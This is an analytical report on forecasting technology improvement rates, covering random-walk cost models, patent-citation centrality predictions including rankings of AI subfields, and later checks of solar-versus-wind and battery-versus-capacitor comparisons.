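Production mostly grew exponentially, so Wright's formula, which uses production, and Moore's, which uses time, gave nearly the same results. Lafond and colleagues later found that forecasts from the two are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Using production instead of time therefore does little to reduce forecast errors when a technology departs from its trend.

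Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, changed the way the noise works. Nagy and colleagues had assumed that costs scatter around a fixed line and return to it after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) − k + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, k is the improvement rate and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the path, so a forecast starts from the latest cost instead of the old trend line. This makes forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

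Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They estimated each rate from only six years of costs and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the model predicts, but they were larger than it predicts when it treats each year's shock as independent. Good years tended to follow good years, and a version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well.

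Longer cost histories also gave better forecasts, up to 17 years, the longest tested in detail. This is good evidence that rates persist, because if they drifted quickly, a short recent window would do better. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, though, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted. Fewer technologies have records that long, so this is only weak evidence of an eventual slowdown.

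### How far to trust an early rate

In the version with independent shocks, the variance of the error in forecasting log cost is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record, one less than the number of yearly observations. The first term, K²τ, comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if one knew the true rate. The second, K²τ²/m, comes from having estimated the rate from a short record. It overtakes the first once the forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back.

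The standard error of the rate is K/√m. The table shows this error for a technology like solar modules, for which Farmer and Lafond estimate k at 0.10 and K at 0.15.

| Yearly changes (m) | Standard error of k | With K = 0.15 | 95% interval for k = 0.10 | Typical error ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | K/2 | 0.075 | −0.14 to 0.34 | factor of 2.4 |
| 9 | K/3 | 0.050 | −0.02 to 0.22 | factor of 2.0 |
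| 25 | K/5 | 0.030 | 0.04 to 0.16 | factor of 1.8 |

Four yearly changes are too few to show whether such a technology is getting cheaper at all, and nine still leave a little doubt. The intervals account for a short record also giving a poor estimate of K. They don't account for any tendency of good years to follow good years, which would raise the standard errors by about a third, to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04.

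Collecting more data within the same period doesn't help much. In this model the best estimate of k is the total change in log cost divided by the number of years, so only the first and last points matter. The slope of a straight line fitted to 26 yearly points with independent scatter of 0.15 would have a standard error of 0.004, compared with 0.030 in the table. If shocks are permanent, error margins from fitted lines, including those for the thirty measured rates, are much too narrow.

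The same model explains when a forecast of no change should be more accurate than one that uses the trend. Ignoring the trend adds k²τ² to the expected squared error, while using a trend estimated from m yearly changes adds K²τ²/m. Using the trend is therefore better at any forecast horizon if k is larger than its standard error, K/√m. At the solar values, this takes three yearly changes. For optical storage, if a 3.6-fold step occurs at random about once every eleven years, K is about three times k, and it takes about ten yearly changes.

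Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the noise in yearly changes, K, was roughly 0.02 + 0.76k, where k is the yearly improvement rate. At that level of noise, a technology improving at 0.40 a year needs three yearly changes before its rate is twice its standard error, while one improving at 0.05 needs six and one at 0.02 needs thirteen. A fast challenger can therefore be identified sooner, but not by nearly as much as the twentyfold range of rates suggests. The true advantage may be larger, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with statistically significant improvement, and a slow technology passes that filter only if it has little noise.

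The date when one technology will overtake another is even less certain. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which an alternative to solar modules costs a third as much in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. If the alternative's cost never varies, their formula gives the chance that solar is cheaper as 50% in 2024, about 72% in 2030 and 90% around 2045.

The solar forecast's central path has the module cost falling from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26, well inside the forecast's margin of error.

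### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts disagree most directly about what follows a good year. Step And Wait predicts a pause, while Farmer and Lafond found that another good year is more likely than usual. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Step And Wait tracks the best product on sale, so its record rises only when someone launches a better one and never falls. Farmer and Lafond tracked costs, which can move a little every year in either direction, and averaging costs over each year makes changes in consecutive years look more alike. Over several decades, a series of random steps is in any case hard to distinguish from a random walk with a large K.

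Differences in metrics also explain some of the disagreement about how fast technologies improve. Sood and colleagues' exponential fits give 0.31 for magnetic storage and 0.06 for batteries, close to the 0.32 and 0.07 that Magee's group found with similar measures. For LEDs, Sood's group found 0.13 and Magee's group found 0.36, because Sood's group measured light per watt and Magee's group measured light per lamp. Metrics don't explain the gap for optical storage, where both groups measured storage density, one by area and the other by volume, yet found rates of 0.12 and 0.27.

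Phthalic anhydride appears on both sides of the argument. Its yield from naphthalene is Murray's example of a curve that flattened after 1958. It is also one of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, and its price fell by about 8% a year over an 18-year record that ended by about 1972. These findings are compatible because yield from one raw material has a physical ceiling, but producers could still cut costs by switching to orthoxylene or building larger plants. An improvement rate is therefore more likely to reach a limit when the technology is defined narrowly.

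A technology's total cost can also start to fall more slowly even when each part's rate of change stays constant. If half of a project's cost falls by 4% a year and the other half does not change, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only 1.2% a year two decades later. Baumgärtner and Farmer find this pattern in onshore wind power and therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Measuring the parts separately makes it possible to predict such a slowdown before it appears in the total.

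The selection of technologies biases the cost studies toward steady rates. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, so their data excluded technologies that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. A forecaster with only the first half of those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

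None of these datasets can settle whether technologies start slowly. Sood and colleagues, and M'Hamdi and Jeong, counted only products on sale, and Nagy and colleagues required production figures. But Foster attributes a flat start to exploration, and most of that exploration takes place before there is anything to sell. Steady rates among commercial products are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory technology with a flat record will stay flat.

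## Predicting improvement rates from patents, including those of AI subfields

Estimating an improvement rate from performance takes years of comparable figures, which few young technologies have, but many do have patents. Each patent is dated and cites the earlier patents it builds on, so Magee's group looked for features of a technology's patents that correlate with a high k. An analyst could use such a feature to estimate a challenger's rate before anyone had tracked its performance, perhaps before it was on sale.

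### Ten features of a patent set

Benson and Magee tried to predict improvement rates from patents for 28 technologies whose rates the group had already measured from performance records. Examiners file US patents under both an American and an international classification, so to find the patents for each technology, Benson and Magee chose a class from each system and took the patents filed under both. For milling machines, they used US class 409 and international class B23C. The 28 sets cover 1976 to 2013 and contain more than a tenth of all US patents.

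They then calculated ten figures for each set and correlated each figure with k.

| Feature of the patent set | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years, per patent | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
| Average date of the patents it cites | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
| Average age of the patents it cites | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Citations received in total, per patent | 0.48 | 0.009 |
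| Share of citations that arrive within three years | 0.39 | 0.039 |
| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | 0.38 | 0.043 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of citations that go to other domains | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Early citations predict improvement rates best. Patents received an average of about three citations within three years. Domain averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.6, and technologies near the top of that range tended to improve fastest. Benson and Magee suggest that important inventions, which other inventors take up quickly, produce both the citations and the improvement, rather than the citations causing the improvement.

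Benson and Magee measured research effort by the number of patents and found no significant relation between it and k. But with only 28 domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant. Theirs was 0.33, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.63, so effort could well have a real effect. Citations to science correlated more weakly with k, and that correlation fell to −0.03 when they kept only the 100 most-cited patents in each domain. Science may reach inventors mainly through their education and personal contacts, which citations don't record.

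Their preferred model uses two of the ten features and accounts for 64% of the variation in k:

k = −31.13 + 0.0155 × average publication year + 0.141 × early citations per patent

One more early citation per patent adds 0.14 to the predicted rate. A patent set that is ten years newer on average gets an extra 0.155, which is more than the measured rates of half the technologies in the group's data.

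That bonus for newness is a problem when comparing challengers. Benson and Magee suspect that newer domains look faster partly because slow newcomers never attract enough development to appear in a dataset. If they are right, a recent start among established technologies is a sign of having survived. But all challengers are recent, so the formula gives the bonus to every one of them, including those that will fail.

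In one of two checks, Benson and Magee split the 28 domains at random into halves ten times and recalculated each correlation in all 20 halves. The correlation for early citations had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across the halves, compared with 0.20 for the number of patents, so a few unusual domains can't be responsible for the early-citation correlation. In this check, however, they didn't use one half to predict the improvement rates in the other.

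For the other check, Benson and Magee used only the patents available at earlier dates. The two strongest features held up with patents as much as 12 years old, and they conclude that the model gives meaningful forecasts for 12 years ahead. The check supports a weaker claim, because the performance figures behind the measured rates mostly cover years before 2001, even where the group kept only those from 1976 onwards. The record for passenger aircraft ends in 1975, a year before the patent data begin. The check shows that an analyst in 2001 could have used patents to produce much the same ranking of past rates, but not whether those rates would continue.

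Some of the unexplained variation comes from errors in the measured rates. Benson and Magee estimate that even a perfect theory would reach an R² of only 0.80 to 0.84, though they had to judge the size of those errors subjectively. The method's appeal is its speed, since an experienced user needs under three hours for an estimate, whereas searching for performance data takes more than 30 hours and may find none.

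Benson and Magee (2016), in *Using Enhanced Patent Data for Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*, applied the formula to 15 technologies, most of them adapted from a magazine's list of breakthroughs. Nuclear fusion and food engineering had estimated rates of about −0.10, which would mean they get worse every year. Benson and Magee read this as a sign that the formula can't distinguish between slowly improving technologies. Online learning had an estimated rate of 0.76, a doubling every eleven months, based on 197 patents. Those patents averaged 6.6 early citations, well above the original data's maximum of 4.6, and it is unclear what aspect of online learning would be doubling.

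The list also included computing with artificial neural networks, at 0.407. That is faster than the measured rate for processors (0.363) but slower than the rates listed for online learning, digital representation (which includes virtual reality) and information security. The estimate was based on 361 patents, and a reading of a sample suggested about 29% of them were irrelevant.

### Centrality in the citation network

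A patent's citation count does not measure what the citing patents led to. An invention with two citations may start an industry, while the ten patents that cite another invention lead to no further inventions. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, therefore used patent centrality, which measures how many citation paths between other patents run through a given one. If three chains of earlier inventions lead to a patent and four chains of later inventions lead away from it, twelve paths (three times four) pass through it.

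Raw path counts aren't comparable, because older patents have had longer to collect citations and patents in some fields cite more than those in others. To correct for this, Triulzi and colleagues built 1,000 shuffled versions of the entire US citation network. As Singh and colleagues describe the procedure, if patent A cites B and patent C cites D, a shuffle can make A cite D and C cite B, provided that A and C date from the same year, B and D do too, and the technical classes match in the required way. Every patent keeps its number of citations, their ages and the share that stay within its class. The researchers compare a patent's real path count with its counts in the shuffled networks, then rank the result against other patents granted in the same year. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and a typical patent scores 0.5.

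New patents have had no time to attract citations, so Triulzi and colleagues score a domain by the patents that its own patents cite. They average those scores over the domain. The formula they fitted to 30 domains is approximately

k = c × exp(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is the domain's average centrality and c, a little above 1, corrects for having fitted logarithms. Because X sits in an exponent, small differences matter a great deal. Raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the predicted rate by 1.9.

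Centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in the logarithm of k. The two-variable model of 2015 accounted for the same share of the variation in k itself, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. The new measure was tested more rigorously, however. Triulzi and Magee explain that the group fitted formulas to a random half of the domains and used them to predict the other half, then repeated this with the patents available in each year up to 2015. Centrality gave the most accurate predictions, and its results depended least on which domains or years were used in the fit.

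Predictions for domains that weren't used to fit the model are somewhat worse than 64% suggests. *Every technology domain has a measurable rate of improvement*, a description of the method by TechNext, the company the researchers founded, gives an out-of-sample correlation of about 0.72 for the group's 2021 study. Squaring that correlation shows that the predictions explain about 52% of the variation.

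The 2021 study, the published version of Singh and colleagues' work, extended the method to almost the entire US patent system. The researchers paired every American patent class with every international one, about 284,000 pairs, and looked for overlaps, rather than starting with a technology and looking for its patents. More than half of the pairs share no patents. The researchers also dropped pairs that share fewer patents than chance would produce. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards, for example, share two patents, while random filing would give about nine. After they discarded overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, 1,757 domains remained, covering 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015.

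The published rates run from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a class of software that exchanges information between systems, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year, and the domains that beat Moore's law are mostly software.

These percentages appear to be k multiplied by 100. If so, the fastest domain has a k of 2.16, so its performance grows almost ninefold every year and 2.4 billion-fold in a decade. The fastest of the 30 technologies in the group's measured data has a k of only 0.651, and none of the 30 is software. The very high rates are extrapolations, made with a formula in which a small difference in centrality has a large effect.

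Singh and colleagues also report that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in its improvement rate, and they take this as evidence against the idea that more research effort brings faster improvement. But this result follows partly from their method, because they estimated the rates from patent centrality, and the shuffling removes much of the effect of a field's size.

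### Predicted against measured rates

Triulzi and Magee list the measured and predicted rates for each of the 30 domains. The table shows the nine domains where the prediction is off by a factor of two or more, and seven others for comparison.

| Domain | Measured k | Predicted k | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 | 4.0 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 | 3.7 |
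| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 3.1 |
| Electric motors | 0.031 | 0.077 | 2.5 |
| Incandescent lighting | 0.045 | 0.101 | 2.2 |
| Camera sensitivity | 0.156 | 0.341 | 2.2 |
| Combustion engines | 0.057 | 0.124 | 2.2 |
| Optical storage | 0.271 | 0.403 | 1.5 |
| Electrical telecommunication | 0.143 | 0.177 | 1.2 |
| Processors | 0.363 | 0.436 | 1.2 |
| Semiconductor memory | 0.432 | 0.454 | 1.1 |
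| LED lighting | 0.362 | 0.281 | 0.8 |
| Magnetic storage | 0.319 | 0.234 | 0.7 |
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Passenger aircraft | 0.122 | 0.059 | 0.5 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 0.4 |

Across all 30 domains, the typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.5. That is respectable for a method that uses no performance data, since the measured rates vary by a factor of 54. The formula was fitted to these same domains, so its predictions for new ones should be a little less accurate. It overestimates the rates of ten of the eleven slowest domains, so it will usually predict faster improvement for a slow technology than actually occurs.

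An error in k compounds over time. Electronic computation improves 27-fold in ten years at its measured rate, but would improve 27,000-fold at the predicted rate. Singh and colleagues suggest that a central technology might improve quickly because it draws on advances made elsewhere or because other technologies use it heavily. Almost every field uses computers, which could make their patents central whether or not computers are improving unusually fast.

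For genome sequencing, the predicted improvement was too low, at 3.5-fold per decade compared with a measured 19-fold. Costs fell even faster after 2007, when a new generation of sequencing machines came into use. One possible explanation for the low prediction is that ideas in this field travel mainly through scientific papers, which aren't part of the patent network, so the network misses many of the links. Benson and Magee found that 93% of genome-sequencing patents cite something other than a patent, usually a scientific paper, compared with 43% of patents across the domains they studied.

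A formula that fits well across 30 technologies can still be unreliable for comparing two competing ones. Most of this formula's success comes from distinguishing technologies that do not compete, such as hybrid corn and fibre optics. It correctly ranks two of the three pairs of rivals in the earlier section on measured rates, placing LEDs ahead of incandescent bulbs and optical ahead of electrical telecommunication, but the measured rates in each of these pairs differ by a factor of more than four. In data storage, where the measured rates are close, it predicts much faster improvement for the optical disc, although the magnetic disk improved slightly faster. It also ranks batteries and capacitors in the wrong order.

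The prediction errors in the 30 domains give a rough idea of how far to trust a comparison between two technologies. The natural logarithms of the predicted and measured rates differ with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If errors for different technologies are independent and normally distributed, a technology with twice another's predicted rate has about a 79% chance of actually improving faster. At four times the predicted rate, the chance is 95%. If half of the variance in the errors comes from mistakes in the measured rates, as Benson and Magee's estimate for their own model would suggest, the 79% rises to about 88%.

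The share of variation the formula explains also depends on how much the candidates differ. If a funder were choosing among rival technologies whose predicted rates typically lie within about a third of their average, and the errors were the same, centrality would account for only about 20% of the variation in their true rates.

All these versions of the method are also based on nearly the same set of technologies, which, like the set in the cost studies, excludes any that failed early. Since a funder worries most about backing a technology that fails early, it would help to know whether the patents for such technologies differed from those for the technologies studied.

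### Ranking the subfields of AI

AI has no single measure of performance, so in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) estimated the improvement rates of its subfields from patents. They list seven things a proper measure would have to include, among them accuracy, speed, energy use and how easily people can understand a system's conclusions. Existing tests cover only some of these.

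They selected US patents granted up to September 2020 that fall into certain AI classes, combine a related class with an AI keyword, or contain three such keywords. Many patents mention AI only as background, so they searched for keywords only in the abstract and legal claims. This left 19,978 patents. They sorted these into technical methods and applications, then recalculated centrality with the newer data and put the averages into the 2020 formula.

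| Type | Subfield | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 |
| Method | Multi-task learning | 0.86 |
| Method | Cognitive modelling | 0.73 |
| Method | Logic programming | 0.73 |
| Method | Meta-learning | 0.69 |
| Method | Semi-supervised learning | 0.65 |
| Application | Natural language generation | 1.96 |
| Application | Predictive analytics | 1.38 |
| Application | Dialogue | 1.20 |
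| Application | Sentiment analysis | 1.15 |
| Application | Distributed AI | 0.92 |
| Application | Knowledge representation | 0.76 |
| Application | Speech processing | 0.72 |
| Application | Autonomous vehicles | 0.66 |
| Application | Robotics | 0.59 |
| Application | Computer vision | 0.47 |
| Application | Signal separation | 0.27 |
| Application | Brain-computer interfaces | 0.10 |

Rezazadegan and colleagues single out rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning and knowledge representation as important for the future of AI, and of deep learning in particular. Rule-based machine learning, the leading method, searches data for many local rules instead of fitting one model to everything. In the older expert systems, people wrote the rules by hand. Multi-task learning trains a system on several problems at once. Meta-learning uses experience from some problems to design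 or tune the way a system learns others. Knowledge representation encodes facts about the world in a form computers can use.

Neural networks and deep learning, which they treat as one subfield, had an estimated improvement rate below the average for methods. They call this perhaps their most striking result, and find it plausible because deep learning's demand for computing power was growing faster than chips were improving. They cite an estimate that, in practice, improving a model's performance n-fold takes n⁹ times as much computation, so doubling performance would take 512 times as much. They also point to energy use and the difficulty of explaining what a neural network does. They conclude that deep learning could run into a bottleneck, and that its researchers should borrow from faster-improving methods such as rule-based learning.

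The prediction about methods has not held up well. The leading AI systems since then have been large language models, which are deep neural networks. Their developers improved them largely by training them with more computing power on more and better data, and by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Companies have kept paying for more computing power, and now spend far more than the $4.6 million that Rezazadegan and colleagues quote for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Reinforcement learning and transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) are both central to how companies build language models, but they also appear among the methods with average or low predicted rates.

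The predictions for two of the four favoured subfields look better if the subfields are defined loosely. One language model can translate, summarise and write code, which is multi-task learning in a broad sense. It can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which some researchers describe as meta-learning. But these abilities came from deep learning, which had a low estimated improvement rate. Rule-based machine learning has produced nothing that competes with language models at writing or programming.

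The ranking of applications was much more accurate than the ranking of methods. Natural language generation ranked first by a wide margin and dialogue ranked third, in patent data that end two years before the release of ChatGPT. An investor who followed both rankings in 2020 would have chosen language generation but funded the wrong methods for building it.

Rezazadegan and colleagues hold that k is intrinsic to a technology, so extra spending doesn't speed up a slow one. If they are right, deep learning's progress shows that it was never slow and that the estimate of its rate was wrong. If deep learning advanced so far only because companies spent heavily on it, including on chips, then the estimated rate isn't a fixed property of the technology, and a ranking by rate is not enough to decide where to invest.

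The formula uses average centrality, which may account for part of the error. Suppose the first 100 patents on a method have an average centrality of 0.75. The method catches on, and companies file 900 more patents on routine uses of it, with an average of 0.5. The overall average falls to 0.525, and the predicted rate falls to a quarter of what it was, although the original work is no less important. Deep learning had many more patents than rule-based learning but a smaller share with high centrality, as one would expect if this had happened. Rezazadegan and colleagues note that AI patents usually apply AI to some other technology, so their centrality may partly reflect that technology.

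Averaging over time causes a related problem. A single category for neural networks mixes patents from decades when they were small and not very useful with patents from the years after 2012, when deep learning took off. The average for an old technology can therefore hide a new branch that is improving fast. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores dates in this way.

Chance also affects the ranking. Small patent sets give noisier averages, and the top-ranked of some twenty methods has probably benefited from luck. If a set has 25 patents whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, its average has a standard error of 0.05, enough to move the predicted rate by more than a third. The formula adds its own error. By the rough calculation above, there is only a 63% chance that rule-based learning, at 0.92, is really improving faster than meta-learning, at 0.69.

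Rezazadegan and colleagues couldn't test their predicted rates against measured ones, so they looked for reasons why each might be right. They argue that rule-based learning is at the top of the ranking because it draws on several other fields, such as genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic. But they also found that neural-network patents cite many other technical fields, and neural networks rank below average, so this explanation does little to support the ranking.

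### Open methods and secret ones

AI researchers publish many of their most important ideas without patenting them. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which nobody patented. Meta released the programming library PyTorch and its Llama language models for others to use. Patent offices in the United States and Europe also restrict patents on abstract ideas, which excludes some mathematical methods altogether.

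Inventors can patent work that builds on an open method, but when they acknowledge the method, they cite a paper or a piece of software. The network contains only links between patents, so two hundred patents that build on the same paper may look unrelated. Citations to a patented idea can also be missing from the network. Google's researchers patented the transformer, but they also described it in a paper, which anyone can cite instead of the patent.

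This probably biases the comparison against deep learning, whose researchers are used to posting papers and code straight away. A method that companies developed mostly for their own products would be more fully documented in patents. Nobody has measured this bias, but it could be large, judging by genome sequencing, where patents also rely heavily on papers and the predicted rate was less than half the measured rate.

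Secrecy hides progress more completely. A company that finds a better way to train a model can keep it secret, especially if it would be hard to detect a competitor using the same method. Since about 2023, the leading developers have published much less about how they train their best models. A patent would require them to disclose the method, so recent advances may be missing from both patents and papers.

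Rezazadegan and colleagues suggest adding preprints, papers posted online before formal review, to the citation network. This would capture much of the open work that patents miss, and capture it sooner. It would not capture trade secrets, and researchers would first have to show that centrality correlates with measured improvement among papers as it does among patents.

Delay is a problem even for inventions that enter the patent record. A US patent application typically takes around two years to be granted, and Singh and colleagues' version of the method then requires three more years of citations. A technology that doubles its performance every year would improve 32-fold in those five years. Scoring a patent by the older patents it cites avoids the three-year wait, but it measures the importance of the work an inventor started from, which may be a poor guide to an invention that breaks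 sharply with earlier work.

Requiring a minimum number of patents per set excludes some of the youngest technologies. Singh and colleagues left out more than 11,000 overlaps with fewer than 100 patents each, and they acknowledge that these may include some important emerging technologies. TechNext does not claim to forecast breakthroughs outside the patent record.

Patents are most useful where direct measurements don't exist, but AI researchers regularly publish their systems' scores on shared tests, along with the data and computing power they used. Rezazadegan and colleagues point out that figures on accuracy and energy use are available for some models and could be used to measure improvement rates. Those rates would cover only part of what users want from AI, but an analyst could check them against the next year's results.

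## Solar against wind and capacitors against batteries

*On improvement rates for renewable energy technologies* (Benson and Magee, 2014) compared two pairs of technologies by how fast their performance per unit of cost improved. Solar panels improved by 9.0% a year and wind turbines by 2.9%. Capacitors, which store energy as electric charge on surfaces, improved by 21.1% a year, and batteries, which store it in chemical reactions, by 3.1%. An investor who went by these rates alone would have chosen solar over wind and capacitors over batteries, and enough time has passed to check those choices.

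The trends had been fairly steady over long periods, but Benson and Magee warned that projecting them without understanding their causes is "not at all reliable". They looked for causes in each technology's patents and concluded that faster improvement most likely comes from using newer knowledge and having a larger share of very important inventions. They did not claim to have proved this, and four technologies are too few to prove much. A patent feature unrelated to improvement has a one in twelve chance of ranking four technologies in exactly the order of their improvement rates or exactly the reverse.

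### Solar and wind since 2010

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a survey for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives world averages for new power plants. The table adds the improvement rate, k, that each 15-year fall in cost implies. The capacity factor is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The cost of electricity spreads the costs of building, financing and running a plant over everything it generates.

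| | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cost, 2025 | $667 per kW | $976 per kW |
| Fall since 2010 | 88% | 59% |
| Implied k | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Capacity factor | 16% | 36% |
| Cost of electricity, 2025 | $44 per MWh | $33 per MWh |
| Fall since 2010 | 89% | 71% |
| Implied k | 0.147 | 0.083 |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 511 GW | about 148 GW |

Solar became cheaper than wind, as their improvement rates indicated it would. Both technologies improved faster than in the 2014 study, but solar still improved much faster than wind. In 2010 a kilowatt of solar cost about 2.3 times as much as a kilowatt of wind, and by 2025 it cost a third less. At the 2014 rates their costs would have become equal around 2025, but at the average rates in the table this happened around 2020.

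Solar's advantage over wind is less complete when measured by electricity generated instead of capacity. A kilowatt of wind capacity generates more than twice as much electricity in a year as a kilowatt of solar, so building enough capacity to produce one megawatt-hour a year costs about $310 for wind and $480 for solar. Electricity from new solar plants cost about three and a half times as much as wind power in 2010 and still costs a third more. Developers added three and a half times as much solar capacity as onshore wind in 2025, but the new solar capacity will generate only about one and a half times as much electricity.

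China also affects the comparison, because it builds most of the world's new wind farms and builds them cheaply. Without China, the average cost of electricity is nearly the same for solar ($55) and wind ($51).

Buyers who need power at all hours may prefer solar to wind even at a higher price per megawatt-hour. At good sites, solar plants with enough batteries to meet demand 95% of the time delivered electricity for $54–82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from over $100 in 2020. Wind with batteries generally costs more, because calm weather can last for days. Part of solar's advantage therefore comes from progress in batteries, which the improvement rate for solar panels does not include.

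Wind also did better than its rate suggested. The cost of its electricity fell faster than its installed cost, partly because larger rotors capture more energy per kilowatt of capacity. An investor who rejected wind because it improved by only 2.9% a year would have missed the cheapest source of new electricity in the world, because wind started far enough ahead that slow improvement was enough.

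Solar may not keep improving at the same rate. Panel prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production. With little profit margin left, manufacturers cannot repeat price cuts of that kind. In 2025 the installed cost of solar fell by another 6%, but higher financing costs and slightly lower capacity factors kept the cost of its electricity unchanged.

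Dardour and colleagues project that installed costs will fall by about 40% for solar and 20% for wind by 2035. If the cost of electricity from each source fell by the same percentage as its installed cost, both would produce electricity at about $26 per megawatt-hour in that year. They describe such projections as indicative rather than predictive.

### Two rates for wind

The forecast for solar and wind looks good partly because it uses the 2014 figures. In Triulzi and Magee's 30-domain dataset, which comes from the same research group, the improvement rate k is 0.095 for solar and 0.092 for wind, both measured in watts per dollar. At those rates, solar would have needed about 280 years to catch up with wind from its 2010 installed cost.

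One estimate for wind is three times the other, and scatter around the fitted line does not explain the difference. The dataset's eight points for wind give a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.12, assuming independent errors, and 0.029 is far outside it. The two estimates probably use different price data or cover different years. Baumgärtner and Farmer's figure of about 4% a year for turbines is closer to the 2014 rate. The rate since 2010, 0.059 for whole wind farms, is about halfway between the two estimates.

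An investor in the early 2010s could have found strong evidence for solar over wind or almost none, depending on which data series they used. A comparison based on one short series is worth checking against a second source before acting on it.

### Batteries improved as fast as capacitors

The other pair went wrong. Batteries, the supposedly slow technology, became one of the fastest-improving products in the energy industry.

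The research company BloombergNEF's annual survey found an average lithium-ion battery pack price of $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, 92% below the 2010 price after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). This decline corresponds to a k of 0.16. If the price had fallen at 3.1% a year, it would have dropped by only 39% over the same period.

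Grid batteries improved even faster. Dardour and colleagues report that a complete installation that can run for four hours cost around $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Energy-Storage.News' *IRENA* gives a 2010 figure of $2,634. Energy stored per dollar therefore rose by about 22% a year, roughly the rate Benson and Magee measured for capacitors.

Battery sales then grew, and in 2025 the world added 108–112 gigawatts of battery storage, at least 40% more than in 2024 and more than the gas-fired capacity added in any single year. BloombergNEF expects energy storage installations to grow by another 45% in 2026 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*).

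Supercapacitors, the capacitors that store the most energy, remain a specialist product. They suit jobs that need a burst of power lasting seconds, such as capturing the energy of a braking tram. Yearly figures on their price and sales are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether they kept improving by 21.1% a year. Even if they did, they did not narrow the gap with grid batteries, which improved at about the same pace.

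The average battery price rose 5% in 2026, from $111 in 2025, only the second yearly rise since the survey began. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to soaring demand for energy storage and to trade disruptions. Including 2026 lowers the estimate of k since 2010 from about 0.17 to 0.16, so one bad year has little effect on an estimate that covers this many years.

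The survey also shows that prices can reflect more than technology. A pack costs $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China because of tariffs, taxes and the cost of building domestic supply chains, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). That difference equals about three years of improvement at the long-run rate.

### The battery that the rate left out

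Random error probably doesn't explain the failed forecast. In 2008 Koh and Magee also found improvement rates of 3.1% a year for batteries, plus or minus 1.3 points, and 18.3% for capacitors, plus or minus 10 points. Even the lowest plausible rate for capacitors, 8.3%, was well above the highest for batteries, 4.4%.

Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, think that Koh and Magee's low rate of improvement for batteries mainly reflects lead-acid batteries, the heavy kind that starts a car's engine. Lead-acid was still the cheapest way to store energy in a battery in 2005, and Koh and Magee saw no consistent trend to suggest that another type would overtake it.

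Their lines followed only the best performance in each period, which made such a trend hard to see. Suppose an old type of battery stores five times as much energy per dollar as a new one, but improves by 2% a year while the new one improves by 15%. The best available battery would improve by 2% a year for the first 13 years, until the new type took the lead. Anyone tracking only the best battery would not see the 15% rate until then.

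The researchers put lithium-ion and lead-acid batteries in the same technology domain because both store energy in chemical reactions. As a result, the record of the incumbent lead-acid batteries hid that of lithium-ion, the kind of challenger that improvement rates should reveal.

Ziegler and Trancik studied lithium-ion cells separately. They adjusted 25 price series for inflation and combined the most reliable into one. The price per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity had fallen by about 97% since the cells went on sale in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year (k = 0.14), more than four times the rate for batteries in the 2014 comparison.

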